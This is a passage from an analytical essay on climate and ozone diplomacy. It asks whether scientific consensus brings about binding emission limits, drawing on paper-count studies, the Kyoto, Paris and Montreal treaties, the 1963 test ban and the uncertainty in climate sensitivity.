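In 2021 the panel's best estimate was that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, practically all the warming that had occurred. It published this estimate seven months after the last Kyoto limits expired.

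### Counting the papers that agree

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, so critics could question whether the wording matched what researchers thought. Several groups tried to check this by counting papers.

The historian Naomi Oreskes published the best-known early count, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, in 2004. She reviewed 928 abstracts from refereed journals, published between 1993 and 2003, that a database listed under "global climate change". She sorted them into six categories: explicit endorsement of the consensus that people were warming the climate, studies of impacts, proposals for cutting emissions, methods, past climates, and rejection of the consensus. Three quarters fell into the first three categories, which she counted as accepting the consensus, explicitly or implicitly. The rest dealt with methods or past climates and took no position. No abstract rejected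 the consensus. Her method is rather generous, since someone who studies the effects of drought on maize may never have examined why the climate is warming.

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (John Cook and colleagues, 2013) covered a much larger sample of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. At least two volunteers rated each abstract, without seeing the authors' names, on a seven-level scale from explicit, quantified endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit, quantified rejection. About 66% of the abstracts took no position, 33% endorsed a human cause, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% called it uncertain. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed a human cause. Many of the volunteers were connected with a website that Cook had founded to rebut climate sceptics, which could have biased them. But the team also asked scientists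 to rate their own papers, and about 1,200 replied, only 14% of those contacted. Of the papers they rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed a human cause.

Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry (2021) covered the years since 2012 in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*. They drew 3,000 papers at random from a set of 88,125, rated the abstracts on Cook's scale, and found four that were sceptical of a human cause. They also searched the full set for words typical of sceptical papers and found 28 such papers. Their figure of more than 99% counts every climate paper that did not reject a human cause, including those that did not mention the cause at all, so the rise from 97% to 99% does not show that researchers changed their minds.

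The main objection to these counts is that they measure agreement with a minimal claim, that people cause some warming. Many prominent sceptics accept this and doubt only that the warming is large or dangerous. Only 64 of Cook's abstracts attributed more than half of the warming to people, and when David Legates and colleagues reread those 64, they accepted 41.

Cook's defenders reply that researchers rarely use an abstract to restate what their field takes for granted, and that only nine abstracts explicitly put the human share below half. For a 2014 paper, Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked 1,868 researchers directly about the causes of recent warming. About 90% of those with more than ten climate publications agreed that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause.

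The critics are right that the counts support hazard agreement but don't measure how bad the warming will be or how fast emissions should fall. For the timing of treaties, it matters more that the share of endorsements among papers in Cook's data that took a position rose only marginally between 1991 and 2011. Most researchers who wrote about the cause already agreed on it when governments began to negotiate, so a late change of opinion among them cannot explain why limits came in 1997, or why they later lapsed.

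### The convention of 1992

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. All parties must publish inventories of their emissions and draw up programmes to limit them. Developed countries, which an annex lists by name, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on the results, and the richest must help poorer countries pay for their efforts. Reuters' *US’ exit from key UN climate treaty criticised as self-sabotage* describes the same duties.

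The convention set a non-binding emissions target for developed countries. They were to report on their policies "with the aim of returning" emissions to 1990 levels, with the end of the decade as a suggested date. The European Community wanted a firm commitment, but the United States refused, and the negotiators settled on an aim that lawyers do not generally read as an obligation. US emissions in 2000 were more than 10% above their 1990 level.

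In Article 3, governments also agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing measures. They accepted this principle in the same treaty in which they declined to set limits. Accepting it carried little political risk. The US Senate ratified the convention unanimously, as AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports, and a Republican president championed it.

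### Why Kyoto bound only developed countries

The convention's parties held their first meeting in Berlin in the spring of 1995. They decided that the aim for 2000 was inadequate, that developed countries should negotiate numerical limits for later years, and that developing countries would take on no new commitments in those talks. The last decision rested on the convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that every country shares the duty to protect the climate, but the ones that caused most of the problem and can best afford to act should go first.

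The case for this division is mainly historical. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a century, so today's warming depends on old emissions as well as new ones. According to AP, the United States accounts for nearly a quarter of the carbon dioxide people have emitted since 1850. In the 1990s the average Indian emitted a small fraction of what the average American did, and many Indians had no electricity. Developing countries thought a cap would hinder their escape from poverty, and at Kyoto they even got delegates to delete a draft article that would have let them accept limits voluntarily.

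American senators saw the same division as a reason to refuse. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, they voted 95 to 0 for a resolution drafted by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and the Republican Chuck Hagel. It said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting specific commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not bind the president, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The senators argued that developing countries' emissions were growing quickly and would soon overtake those of the rich world, and they did not challenge climate science in the resolution. They were right about the emissions, and China passed the United States about ten years later.

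American negotiators therefore arrived in Kyoto with incompatible instructions, because the Berlin decision ruled out what the Senate required, but they agreed to limits anyway. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, gave each developed country a ceiling on its average yearly emissions of six greenhouse gases from 2008 to 2012. Together the ceilings came to about 5% below 1990 levels. The European Union had to cut by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Russia could stay at its 1990 level and Australia could go 8% above its own. A country could meet its ceiling partly by buying allowances from others or by paying for cuts in developing countries. Developing countries had to keep reporting but had no ceiling.

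There is some evidence that the science helped to bring about these limits. In July 1996 the American delegation cited the IPCC's 1995 report when it announced that it would support binding targets. But governments had already decided in Berlin to negotiate limits when the IPCC approved its sentence about a "discernible" influence. The report may have strengthened the negotiators' resolve, or given them a good public argument, without starting the process.

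### What happened to the Kyoto limits

President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. He also cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. The White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences about the science, and the Academy replied in June that human activities were causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and temperatures to rise. Bush still called the Protocol "fatally flawed". This episode is about as close as climate history comes to a direct test of whether resolving scientific doubts leads a government to accept a limit, because scientists answered one of Bush's objections within weeks and he continued to refuse because of the others.

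The US refusal also nearly kept the Protocol from entering into force. It needed ratification by 55 states, including developed countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so once the United States pulled out, the Protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, after the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. The Protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

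The limits were fully binding on the states that stayed in the treaty. A country that exceeded its ceiling would have to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30% of that difference. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied, nine of them only by buying allowances or credits. That record is better than the treaty's reputation suggests, but it was due in large part to the collapse of heavy industry in Russia and eastern Europe, which had cut emissions there before the treaty was signed. Canada, which was far above its ceiling, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, so it never faced the penalty.

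In Doha in 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol agreed on an amendment that set a second round of limits, for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new limits. The countries that accepted them, mainly European countries and Australia, produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

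### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments had planned to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in December 2009, and more than a hundred heads of state and government attended. The IPCC had by then called it very likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. But the United States would not accept binding limits that left China out, and China and India refused any binding limits. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord, which some twenty other countries backed. A handful of states objected, so the conference only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord instead of adopting it. In this non-binding agreement, the parties endorsed the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited every large emitter, rich or poor, to state what it was willing to do.

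Diplomats built the Paris Agreement on this last idea. Every party, developed or developing, must submit an emissions plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each new plan is supposed to go further than the last. Parties must also take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their plans and report on their progress. Developed countries must provide finance for poorer ones. But each government chooses its own target, and missing it is not in itself a breach of the treaty. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish anyone. In the Bianet opinion article *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), a researcher who has worked on IPCC reports for three decades calls the lack of automatic penalties a structural flaw.

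The Paris drafters avoided binding targets largely because of the US Senate. President Obama knew he could not get the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty. He could join without them if the agreement added no new duty to cut emissions beyond those in the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. He and later President Biden relied on that convention to join without a new vote, as AP explains. On the final afternoon in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", and an official read out the change as a technical correction. But China, India and others did not want internationally binding caps either, so even a more willing Senate might not have led to another treaty like Kyoto.

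Defenders of the Paris design argue that a treaty with modest duties that nearly every country joins may do more than a strict one that covers a seventh of emissions. They can also point out that in 2015 researchers projected well over 3°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the figure at 2.8°C in October 2026. Some of that improvement comes from cheap solar panels, which might have arrived without any treaty.

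The same UNEP report also contains evidence against this. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. To return to 1.5°C by 2100 with the smallest overshoot the report considers, the world must emit 45% less in 2035 than in 2025. Countries' latest pledges add up to a cut of 11% to 15%, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

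In July 2025 the International Court of Justice interpreted the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had. It advised that states' plans must make an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal and that states must make serious efforts to carry them out. Other courts give weight to such opinions, but the opinions do not bind states. Even on the court's reading, the Agreement requires states to make an effort but does not require them to achieve a particular result, so it sets no binding limit on emissions.

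The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol does set numerical limits on one group of greenhouse gases, the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs. It requires developed and developing countries to cut their use of these gases by 80% or more over roughly three decades. Hydrofluorocarbons make up a small share of total greenhouse gas emissions.

### Fossil fuels in every economy

Fossil fuels supplied about four fifths of the world's energy when governments wrote the convention, and they still do. People use them to heat homes, move freight and make steel, cement and fertiliser. A power station built this year may run for forty years, so its owner loses money if a limit closes it early. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. A government could therefore accept all of the IPCC's findings and still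 prefer that other countries cut first.

Fossil fuels are the main source of income for some states. The UN climate convention requires its parties to take account of countries that depend heavily on producing, exporting or burning them. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide nearly everything by consensus. This has helped Saudi Arabia and other exporters, because a few determined governments can block almost any decision. Fossil-fuel companies have also lobbied against limits, but exporting states would have had reason to resist limits even without that lobbying.

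At their yearly conferences, the parties avoided naming the cause, which is one sign of how hard this has been. They did not call for a move away from fossil fuels in general until they met in Dubai in December 2023, more than thirty years after adopting a convention on the gases those fuels release.

### The position in December 2026

In November 2026, that phrase helped to sink the main agreement at the conference in Antalya, Turkey. The Turkish and Australian chairs proposed a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Union, which they say threatened to walk out while many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness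 on finance. Their publisher, the Third World Network, has long argued the developing countries' case. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate draft decision on cutting emissions, according to the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Both disputes were about who should do what and who should pay. About 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge for electricity to supply 35% of the energy that consumers use by 2035.

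The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. It notified the UN on 27 January 2025 that it was withdrawing again, and ceased to be a party on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The Biden administration had pledged to cut US emissions by 61% to 66% by 2035. UNEP has now removed the American pledge from its totals, and Mail & Guardian reports that this is the main reason the gap between what countries promise and what their policies would achieve appears to have narrowed.

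On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention as well, according to Harvard's environmental law programme, EELP. No earlier administration had moved to leave it. The head of the UN's climate office called the decision a "colossal own goal". The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that formal notice followed on 27 February and takes effect on 27 February 2027. In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party, and the convention still requires it to report and to adopt policies. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

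The January announcement also covered the IPCC, which a country can leave without a year's notice because the panel is not based on a treaty. American researchers can still contribute as individuals if someone nominates and pays for them, but the US government, which once supplied much of the panel's expertise, has given up its part in approving the reports.

In Addis Ababa in October 2026, the remaining members failed for the sixth time to agree on when the next reports should appear, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported. Many want all three volumes (on the physical science, impacts and cutting emissions) in time for the review of progress under the Paris Agreement that concludes in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in calling for later dates for the volumes on impacts and cutting emissions.

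The article in Bianet treats the push for delay as plain obstruction. But according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), supporters of a slower schedule say that nobody should rush scientists to fit a diplomatic calendar, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which would give them less than three years to finish. Even on the fastest schedule proposed, two of the three volumes would miss the end of the review's technical phase in June 2028. Still, two of the four governments that have pressed hardest for delay are large exporters of oil and gas.

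Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that members meeting online in early December approved a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided on the timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, governments will carry out the 2028 review without at least part of the new assessment. Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026) notes that they may then have to choose their next steps without an agreed scientific view on how far warming can be reversed.

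## Does agreement among scientists have to come first?

In 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production while chemists were still investigating the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1997, they agreed to much smaller cuts in greenhouse gases, although climate scientists had broadly agreed on the hazard since at least 1990. Neither case fits easily with the linear model, the view that scientists agree first and policy then follows from their agreement. Many people who know the ozone case well still believe something close to the linear model.

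The linear model claims that states will not accept costly limits while scientists dispute the danger, that the dispute ends if scientists present a single position, and that limits then follow. According to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), for example, policymakers facing an existential risk "listened to science and acted". Anyone who accepts all three claims has good reason to work on scientific consensus first.

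### The case that scientists led the way

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the most careful defence of the idea that scientists brought about the ozone treaty. He studied "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a policy aim. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he argued that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often cannot tell where their country's interests lie. They turn to experts, who may gain lasting influence inside ministries and international secretariats. The governments these experts persuade can then influence other governments.

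Haas applied this account to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drawing on more than 35 interviews. He concluded that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials affected the timing and strictness of the rules on CFCs. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, which changed the situation facing every other government and firm.

Benedick calls an accepted body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution", because the countries began with incompatible positions. An April 1987 meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, supports him. Modellers from several countries ran the proposed controls through their models there and found that their results broadly agreed. Later that month, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told negotiators that opponents of controls could no longer hide behind scientific dissent, and the countries agreed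 on a treaty five months later.

Haas and Benedick are not independent sources, however. A chart of the ozone network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer according to Peter Haas*, includes Benedick alongside Rowland, Molina, Watson and Farman. This makes Haas's conclusion partly true by definition, since a network that includes the chief American negotiator will almost certainly influence the American position. Haas could reply that the interesting question is how a diplomat came to share the chemists' beliefs.

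Haas's claim is also more limited than the linear model's. His theory requires an influential group of experts who agree on the cause, not a consensus among researchers in general, and he expects officials to need these experts most when the problem is uncertain. He concedes that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow their experts.

### Strict ozone rules, modest climate rules

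Doubts about the science did sometimes hold governments back. In 1982, after projections of ozone loss had fallen, members of the US delegation indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Three years later, European leaders dismissed American warnings of a sudden collapse in ozone as scaremongering.

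By 1987, governments no longer let the remaining scientific doubts about ozone stop them from acting. Grundmann (2006) concludes in *Ozone and climate* that ambitious policy does not require a scientific consensus, because governments adopted strict ozone rules under uncertainty but only modest climate rules despite a large consensus.

Benedick sees a consensus and Grundmann sees uncertainty in the same treaty because they have different claims in mind. By 1987, atmospheric chemists agreed that there was a hazard but had no agreed projection. Climate scientists in the 1990s were in a similar position, and Grundmann points out that in 2018 they still disagreed about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The two cases therefore differ less in scientific agreement than he suggests. The comparison still weakens the linear model, since similar levels of agreement preceded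 very different limits.

According to Pielke's essay *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, which is based on a 1998 paper he wrote with Michele Betsill, governments were able to act despite the uncertainty partly because they started with cheap steps such as the American aerosol ban. In 1977 Congress also let the EPA regulate, without proof, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. DuPont had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Deep cuts no longer looked impossible by the time governments discussed them.

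Pielke goes too far when he concludes that scientific uncertainty is never an obstacle. By his own account, some members of Congress used the academy's lower 1982 estimate to argue against regulation. But he and Betsill do expose a gap in the evidence. If affordable substitutes were in sight by 1987, the Montreal Protocol doesn't show whether governments would accept *costly* limits when the science is disputed.

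Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) emphasizes the people who translated the science for negotiators, many of them EPA officials, and the findings they chose. Chlorine build-up in the stratosphere was much easier to project than ozone loss, because the EPA knew roughly how much CFC was being made. Just keeping the main CFCs at their existing concentrations would require cutting emissions by about 85%. Officials could use that figure to argue strongly for deep cuts without settling how much ozone each tonne would destroy. If Litfin is right, the same agreed science could have supported a freeze or a phase-out, depending on who presented it and how.

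### Speaking with one voice

Climate diplomacy was close to a test of whether a single, shared scientific assessment ends disputes. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, Benedick recommended that the US government propose an official international panel on climate, like the joint ozone assessment. Reagan administration officials who had tried to replace him as negotiator a few months earlier supported the plan because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science. The IPCC followed in 1988.

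Among diplomats, the panel largely achieved what its founders wanted. At the 2000 climate conference in The Hague, European and American delegates no longer disagreed much about whether people were changing the climate. The talks still collapsed, with delegates arguing about how far countries could use forests and emissions trading to meet their targets.

Outside the conferences, the scientific dispute continued, especially in the United States. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) thinks the IPCC made this worse. In the ozone dispute, Rowland and a few other scientists had publicly demanded a ban on CFCs, but once the IPCC existed, most climate scientists kept to its agreed text. When drafts of one report leaked in 1999, the lead authors were told to answer journalists with "no comment". In the press, sceptics therefore faced a cautious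 summary rather than equally determined scientists.

Grundmann calls this lesson speculative, and his evidence that publicity matters is fairly thin. In the weeks before the Montreal Protocol, he found eight articles on ozone in *The New York Times* alone and two in the German press. In the month of the Hague conference, German news outlets averaged 19 climate stories each and American ones about one. Both times, the side with more coverage wanted stricter limits. But journalists may write more about issues their government already cares about. His database also held 28 German sources and 438 American ones, and he could not tell how often the less important papers covered climate.

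Pielke doubts that public concern mattered much even for ozone. In an American poll taken a few months after governments signed the Protocol, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth on a list of 28 environmental problems.

### After the dispute ends

The ozone talks after 1987 are the best evidence that limits follow once scientists have settled a question. Within three years of the flights that established what caused the ozone hole, governments had replaced a 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. But substitutes also became available in those years, and it is hard to separate their influence from that of the scientific findings.

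As scientific agreement on climate change grew, the limits weakened. The clearest example is still President Bush, who rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly on scientific grounds and continued to reject it after the National Academy of Sciences had answered him. In *The White House and the Kyoto Protocol*, Tulkens and Tulkens (2006) argue that American policymakers applied a double standard by emphasising the uncertainty in climate science while ignoring the uncertainty in estimates of what Kyoto would cost. If officials mention uncertainty only when it suits them, resolving it removes one of their arguments but doesn't change their reasons for opposing limits.

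### What a limit costs and whom it protects

Cost is probably one of those other reasons. In 1994, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed that a country's position on an environmental treaty depends on how badly the damage would hurt it and how much it would pay to cut emissions. Rating countries as high or low on each factor gives four kinds of country.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
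|---|---|---|
| Low cost of cutting emissions | Bystander | Pusher, which demands strict limits |
| High cost of cutting emissions | Dragger, which resists them | Intermediate |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that countries largely behaved as the theory predicted in the ozone talks. For acid rain in Europe, it explained only the pushers well. When Ian Rowlands applied it to climate policy in 1995, 11 of 24 countries acted as expected. He distinguished three kinds of behaviour, so random guessing would have been right about eight times. Even on ozone, the theory classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end.

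Sunstein sees the United States as a much stronger advocate of ozone limits. He argues that American officials weighed American costs against American benefits, and that this largely explains the fate of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated American costs of about $325 billion and benefits of about $12 billion.

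Unlike the linear model, cost also explains why countries with access to the same science swapped sides between ozone and climate. Britain, which earned a good deal of foreign currency from exporting CFCs, urged caution on ozone while the United States pressed for cuts. On climate, the Europeans wanted stricter limits than the Americans did.

These figures suggest why disputed projections did not prevent the Montreal Protocol. The estimated benefits were about 170 times the costs, so they would still have exceeded the costs if the EPA had overestimated them a hundredfold. For the United States to break even on Kyoto, the benefits would have had to be 27 times what Nordhaus and Boyer estimated. Their estimates were far from settled, though. Shogren (*Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, 1999) warned that the size of the costs and benefits depends on what one chooses to believe. Some researchers calculated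 that the United States could meet its target at a profit.

In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures it would take to deal with it. Sunstein's account also has problems with timing. The White House study, which found that the benefits of ozone controls far exceeded the costs, settled an argument between the EPA and budget officials in 1987, but American diplomats were already asking other countries for deep cuts by then. Sunstein also counts a March 1988 report among the findings that helped lead to the treaty, although the treaty was signed in September 1987.

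An explanation based on cost still depends on science. The American studies of ozone controls relied heavily on skin cancer, which was projected to cause more than five million additional deaths by 2165. Nobody could have made that estimate without first believing that CFCs destroy ozone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments respond to the danger they perceive, and that this perception can change even when the environment does not. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. Agreement that a hazard exists may prompt a government to start weighing costs and benefits, while cost decides the result.

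### Counting the years

If scientific agreement determined when limits were adopted, the time between agreement and limits should be roughly similar in both cases. Whether it is depends on the starting date used.

| Counted from | Ozone, to the limits of 1987 | Climate, to the limits of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 13 years (1974) | 101 years (1896) |
| Joint international assessment | 2 years (1985) | 7 years (1990), or 12 from the Villach meeting of 1985 |
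| Scientists attribute an observed change to human activity | Limits came about two weeks earlier (1987) | 2 years (1995) |
| Governments decide to negotiate limits | 2 years 6 months (March 1985) | 2 years 8 months (April 1995) |

Ozone diplomacy was almost eight times faster than climate diplomacy if both are counted from the first hypothesis, but the two look equally fast if the count starts at a later scientific assessment. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the joint ozone assessment of 1985, and the Kyoto Protocol two years after the IPCC wrote of a "discernible" human influence on climate in 1995. This would suggest that governments act about two years after scientists state a clear conclusion, whatever the subject.

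The two delays match only because they are measured from different kinds of event. The ozone assessment projected future losses and could not explain the ozone hole, whereas the IPCC attributed past warming to human activity. If both delays are measured from a joint assessment, they are two years for ozone and seven or twelve for climate. Binding limits came before attribution for ozone but after it for climate.

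The two cases match only when both are counted from governments' decision to negotiate. That interval measures how long it takes to draft a treaty. Governments set a 1987 deadline in Vienna and a 1997 deadline in Berlin, and they met both. They started both negotiations without waiting for attribution. If scientific agreement affected the timing, it did so mainly by influencing when governments were ready to open talks on limits and how much they would then accept.

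### The test ban of 1963

Scientists don't always have to agree before governments adopt a binding limit. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere while scientists still disagreed about how much harm low doses of radiation from fallout caused. It left out underground tests, partly because scientists also disagreed about how reliably those tests could be distinguished from earthquakes.

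The argument about fallout became public in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists disagreed about the harm from the tiny doses that fallout was giving people all over the world, and they never settled the matter. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis found that leukaemia appeared to rise in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe level. Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists who wanted to end the tests. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, replied that the risk from fallout was no greater than that of being slightly overweight, and might not exist at all.

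Governments cared more about whether they could detect cheating. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere releases debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that can look like those from a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 stations on land could police a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons.

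The agreement lasted only a few months. New American tests suggested that the network would miss much larger explosions than the experts had thought, and the physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were looking for an excuse. By early 1963 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections each could carry out on the other's territory. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

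Negotiators in Moscow eventually left underground nuclear tests out of the ban. In July 1963, they took less than two weeks to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own means of detection. The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 had made both governments more eager to reach some agreement. The ban was also easier for them to accept because they could move their tests underground, much as aerosol manufacturers could switch to butane. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

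The test ban therefore only partly fits the linear model. Governments accepted a limit while scientists disagreed about how much harm fallout did, but they would not accept one where scientists disagreed about detection. Better seismology did not quickly bring a complete ban. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

### What three cases can settle

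Limits don't always follow once scientists agree on a hazard, as climate change shows. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and the test ban without waiting for an agreed projection, so that isn't always necessary either. But in all three cases, most of the relevant scientists accepted that the activity was dangerous and knew why, so these cases don't show whether governments would limit something without that much agreement.

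Three cases are too few to show how many years a scientific consensus saves in reaching a treaty. Ozone and climate also differ in many ways that might matter. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and that developing countries hardly featured in the ozone talks but are central to the climate ones. CFCs also had substitutes, and skin cancer, a risk of ozone loss, is easy to imagine. Any one of these advantages could explain why the ozone treaty succeeded, or it may have taken a combination of them.

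Explanations are easy to choose afterwards, as Grundmann's own work illustrates. In 2002 he rejected the view that ozone was a simple problem and climate a complex one, because solved problems always look easy in retrospect. He recalled that six months before the Montreal Protocol, the chair of the talks had thought a cut of 10% to 20% was the most that was feasible in the next decade. By 2018 Grundmann was calling ozone a "tame" problem, one with a clear solution, and climate a "wicked" one, where people do not agree on what would count as success. He may be right, but his 2002 objection applies to this distinction too.

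The cases are not independent either, because climate diplomats copied the ozone treaties. Researchers study them because they ended in treaties, so the sample leaves out hazards that scientists agreed on but governments ignored.

Comparing countries within one negotiation avoids some of these problems, because every delegation has the same science. Such comparisons favour cost as the explanation, but they cannot show the effect of a change in the science, which reaches every country at once. Showing that requires comparing the same government before and after a finding, and the results are mixed. The lower ozone estimates made American delegates regret the aerosol ban, but the Academy's answer did not change President Bush's mind about Kyoto.

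## How disputed projections affect negotiations

By 2013 the IPCC had little doubt about what was warming the climate, but its range of estimates for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause was no narrower than the one Charney's panel gave in 1979. Governments in this position know that a hazard is real but have to set a limit despite a wide range of projections. Economists have used mathematical models and experiments with students to study how such uncertainty affects treaties. Some conclude that it stops countries from cooperating and others that it helps them agree, largely because they study different kinds of uncertainty.

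### Why the range for climate sensitivity stayed so wide

Climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the oceans had finished warming. Charney's panel worked from the models of two research groups. One group's results were around 2°C and the other's around 4°C, and the panel allowed another half a degree on each side, for a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC kept that range in its first three reports, raised the bottom to 2°C in 2007, and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. The range changed much less than the ozone estimates, which had doubled and then fallen sharply. Grundmann notes that climate change could look like a minimal problem or a catastrophe, depending on which value one assumes.

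Climate modellers disagree mainly about clouds. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the Earth by a little over 1°C. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which brings the total to around 2°C. Clouds could add to this or reduce it, because low clouds reflect sunlight and high ones trap heat. A global model typically divides the atmosphere into boxes about a hundred kilometres wide, far larger than most clouds. Each team therefore has to write approximate rules for how clouds form inside a box, so two teams can agree on all the basic physics and still predict very different amounts of warming.

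Measurements might have settled the matter, but some important ones are missing. Power stations and factories release sulphate particles as well as carbon dioxide, and the particles offset some of the warming by reflecting sunlight. Nobody measured them worldwide for most of the twentieth century. The more warming they offset, the more sensitive the climate must be to carbon dioxide.

Projections for a particular year also depend on how much coal, oil and gas people will burn, unlike climate sensitivity, which measures the warming from a fixed change, a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021, the IPCC's best estimates of warming by the end of the century ran from 1.4°C with very fast cuts in emissions to 4.4°C with very high emissions. Climate research cannot remove the uncertainty about future emissions, since they depend partly on treaties that governments are still negotiating.

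The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021, to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Researchers had combined measured warming with evidence from ancient climates and detailed studies of clouds, and very low values did not fit all of it. Five years later, governments have not adopted any new binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions under the climate treaties. This is only one case, but it gives little support to the idea that the wider range had prevented such limits.

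Governments can also draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. In 2001, President Bush cited gaps in the science as a reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol. That same year, the European Commission's delegation in Washington acknowledged the uncertainties but warned that delay could make climate change faster and more severe (Kolstad, 2003, *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*).

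### A disaster with an unknown threshold

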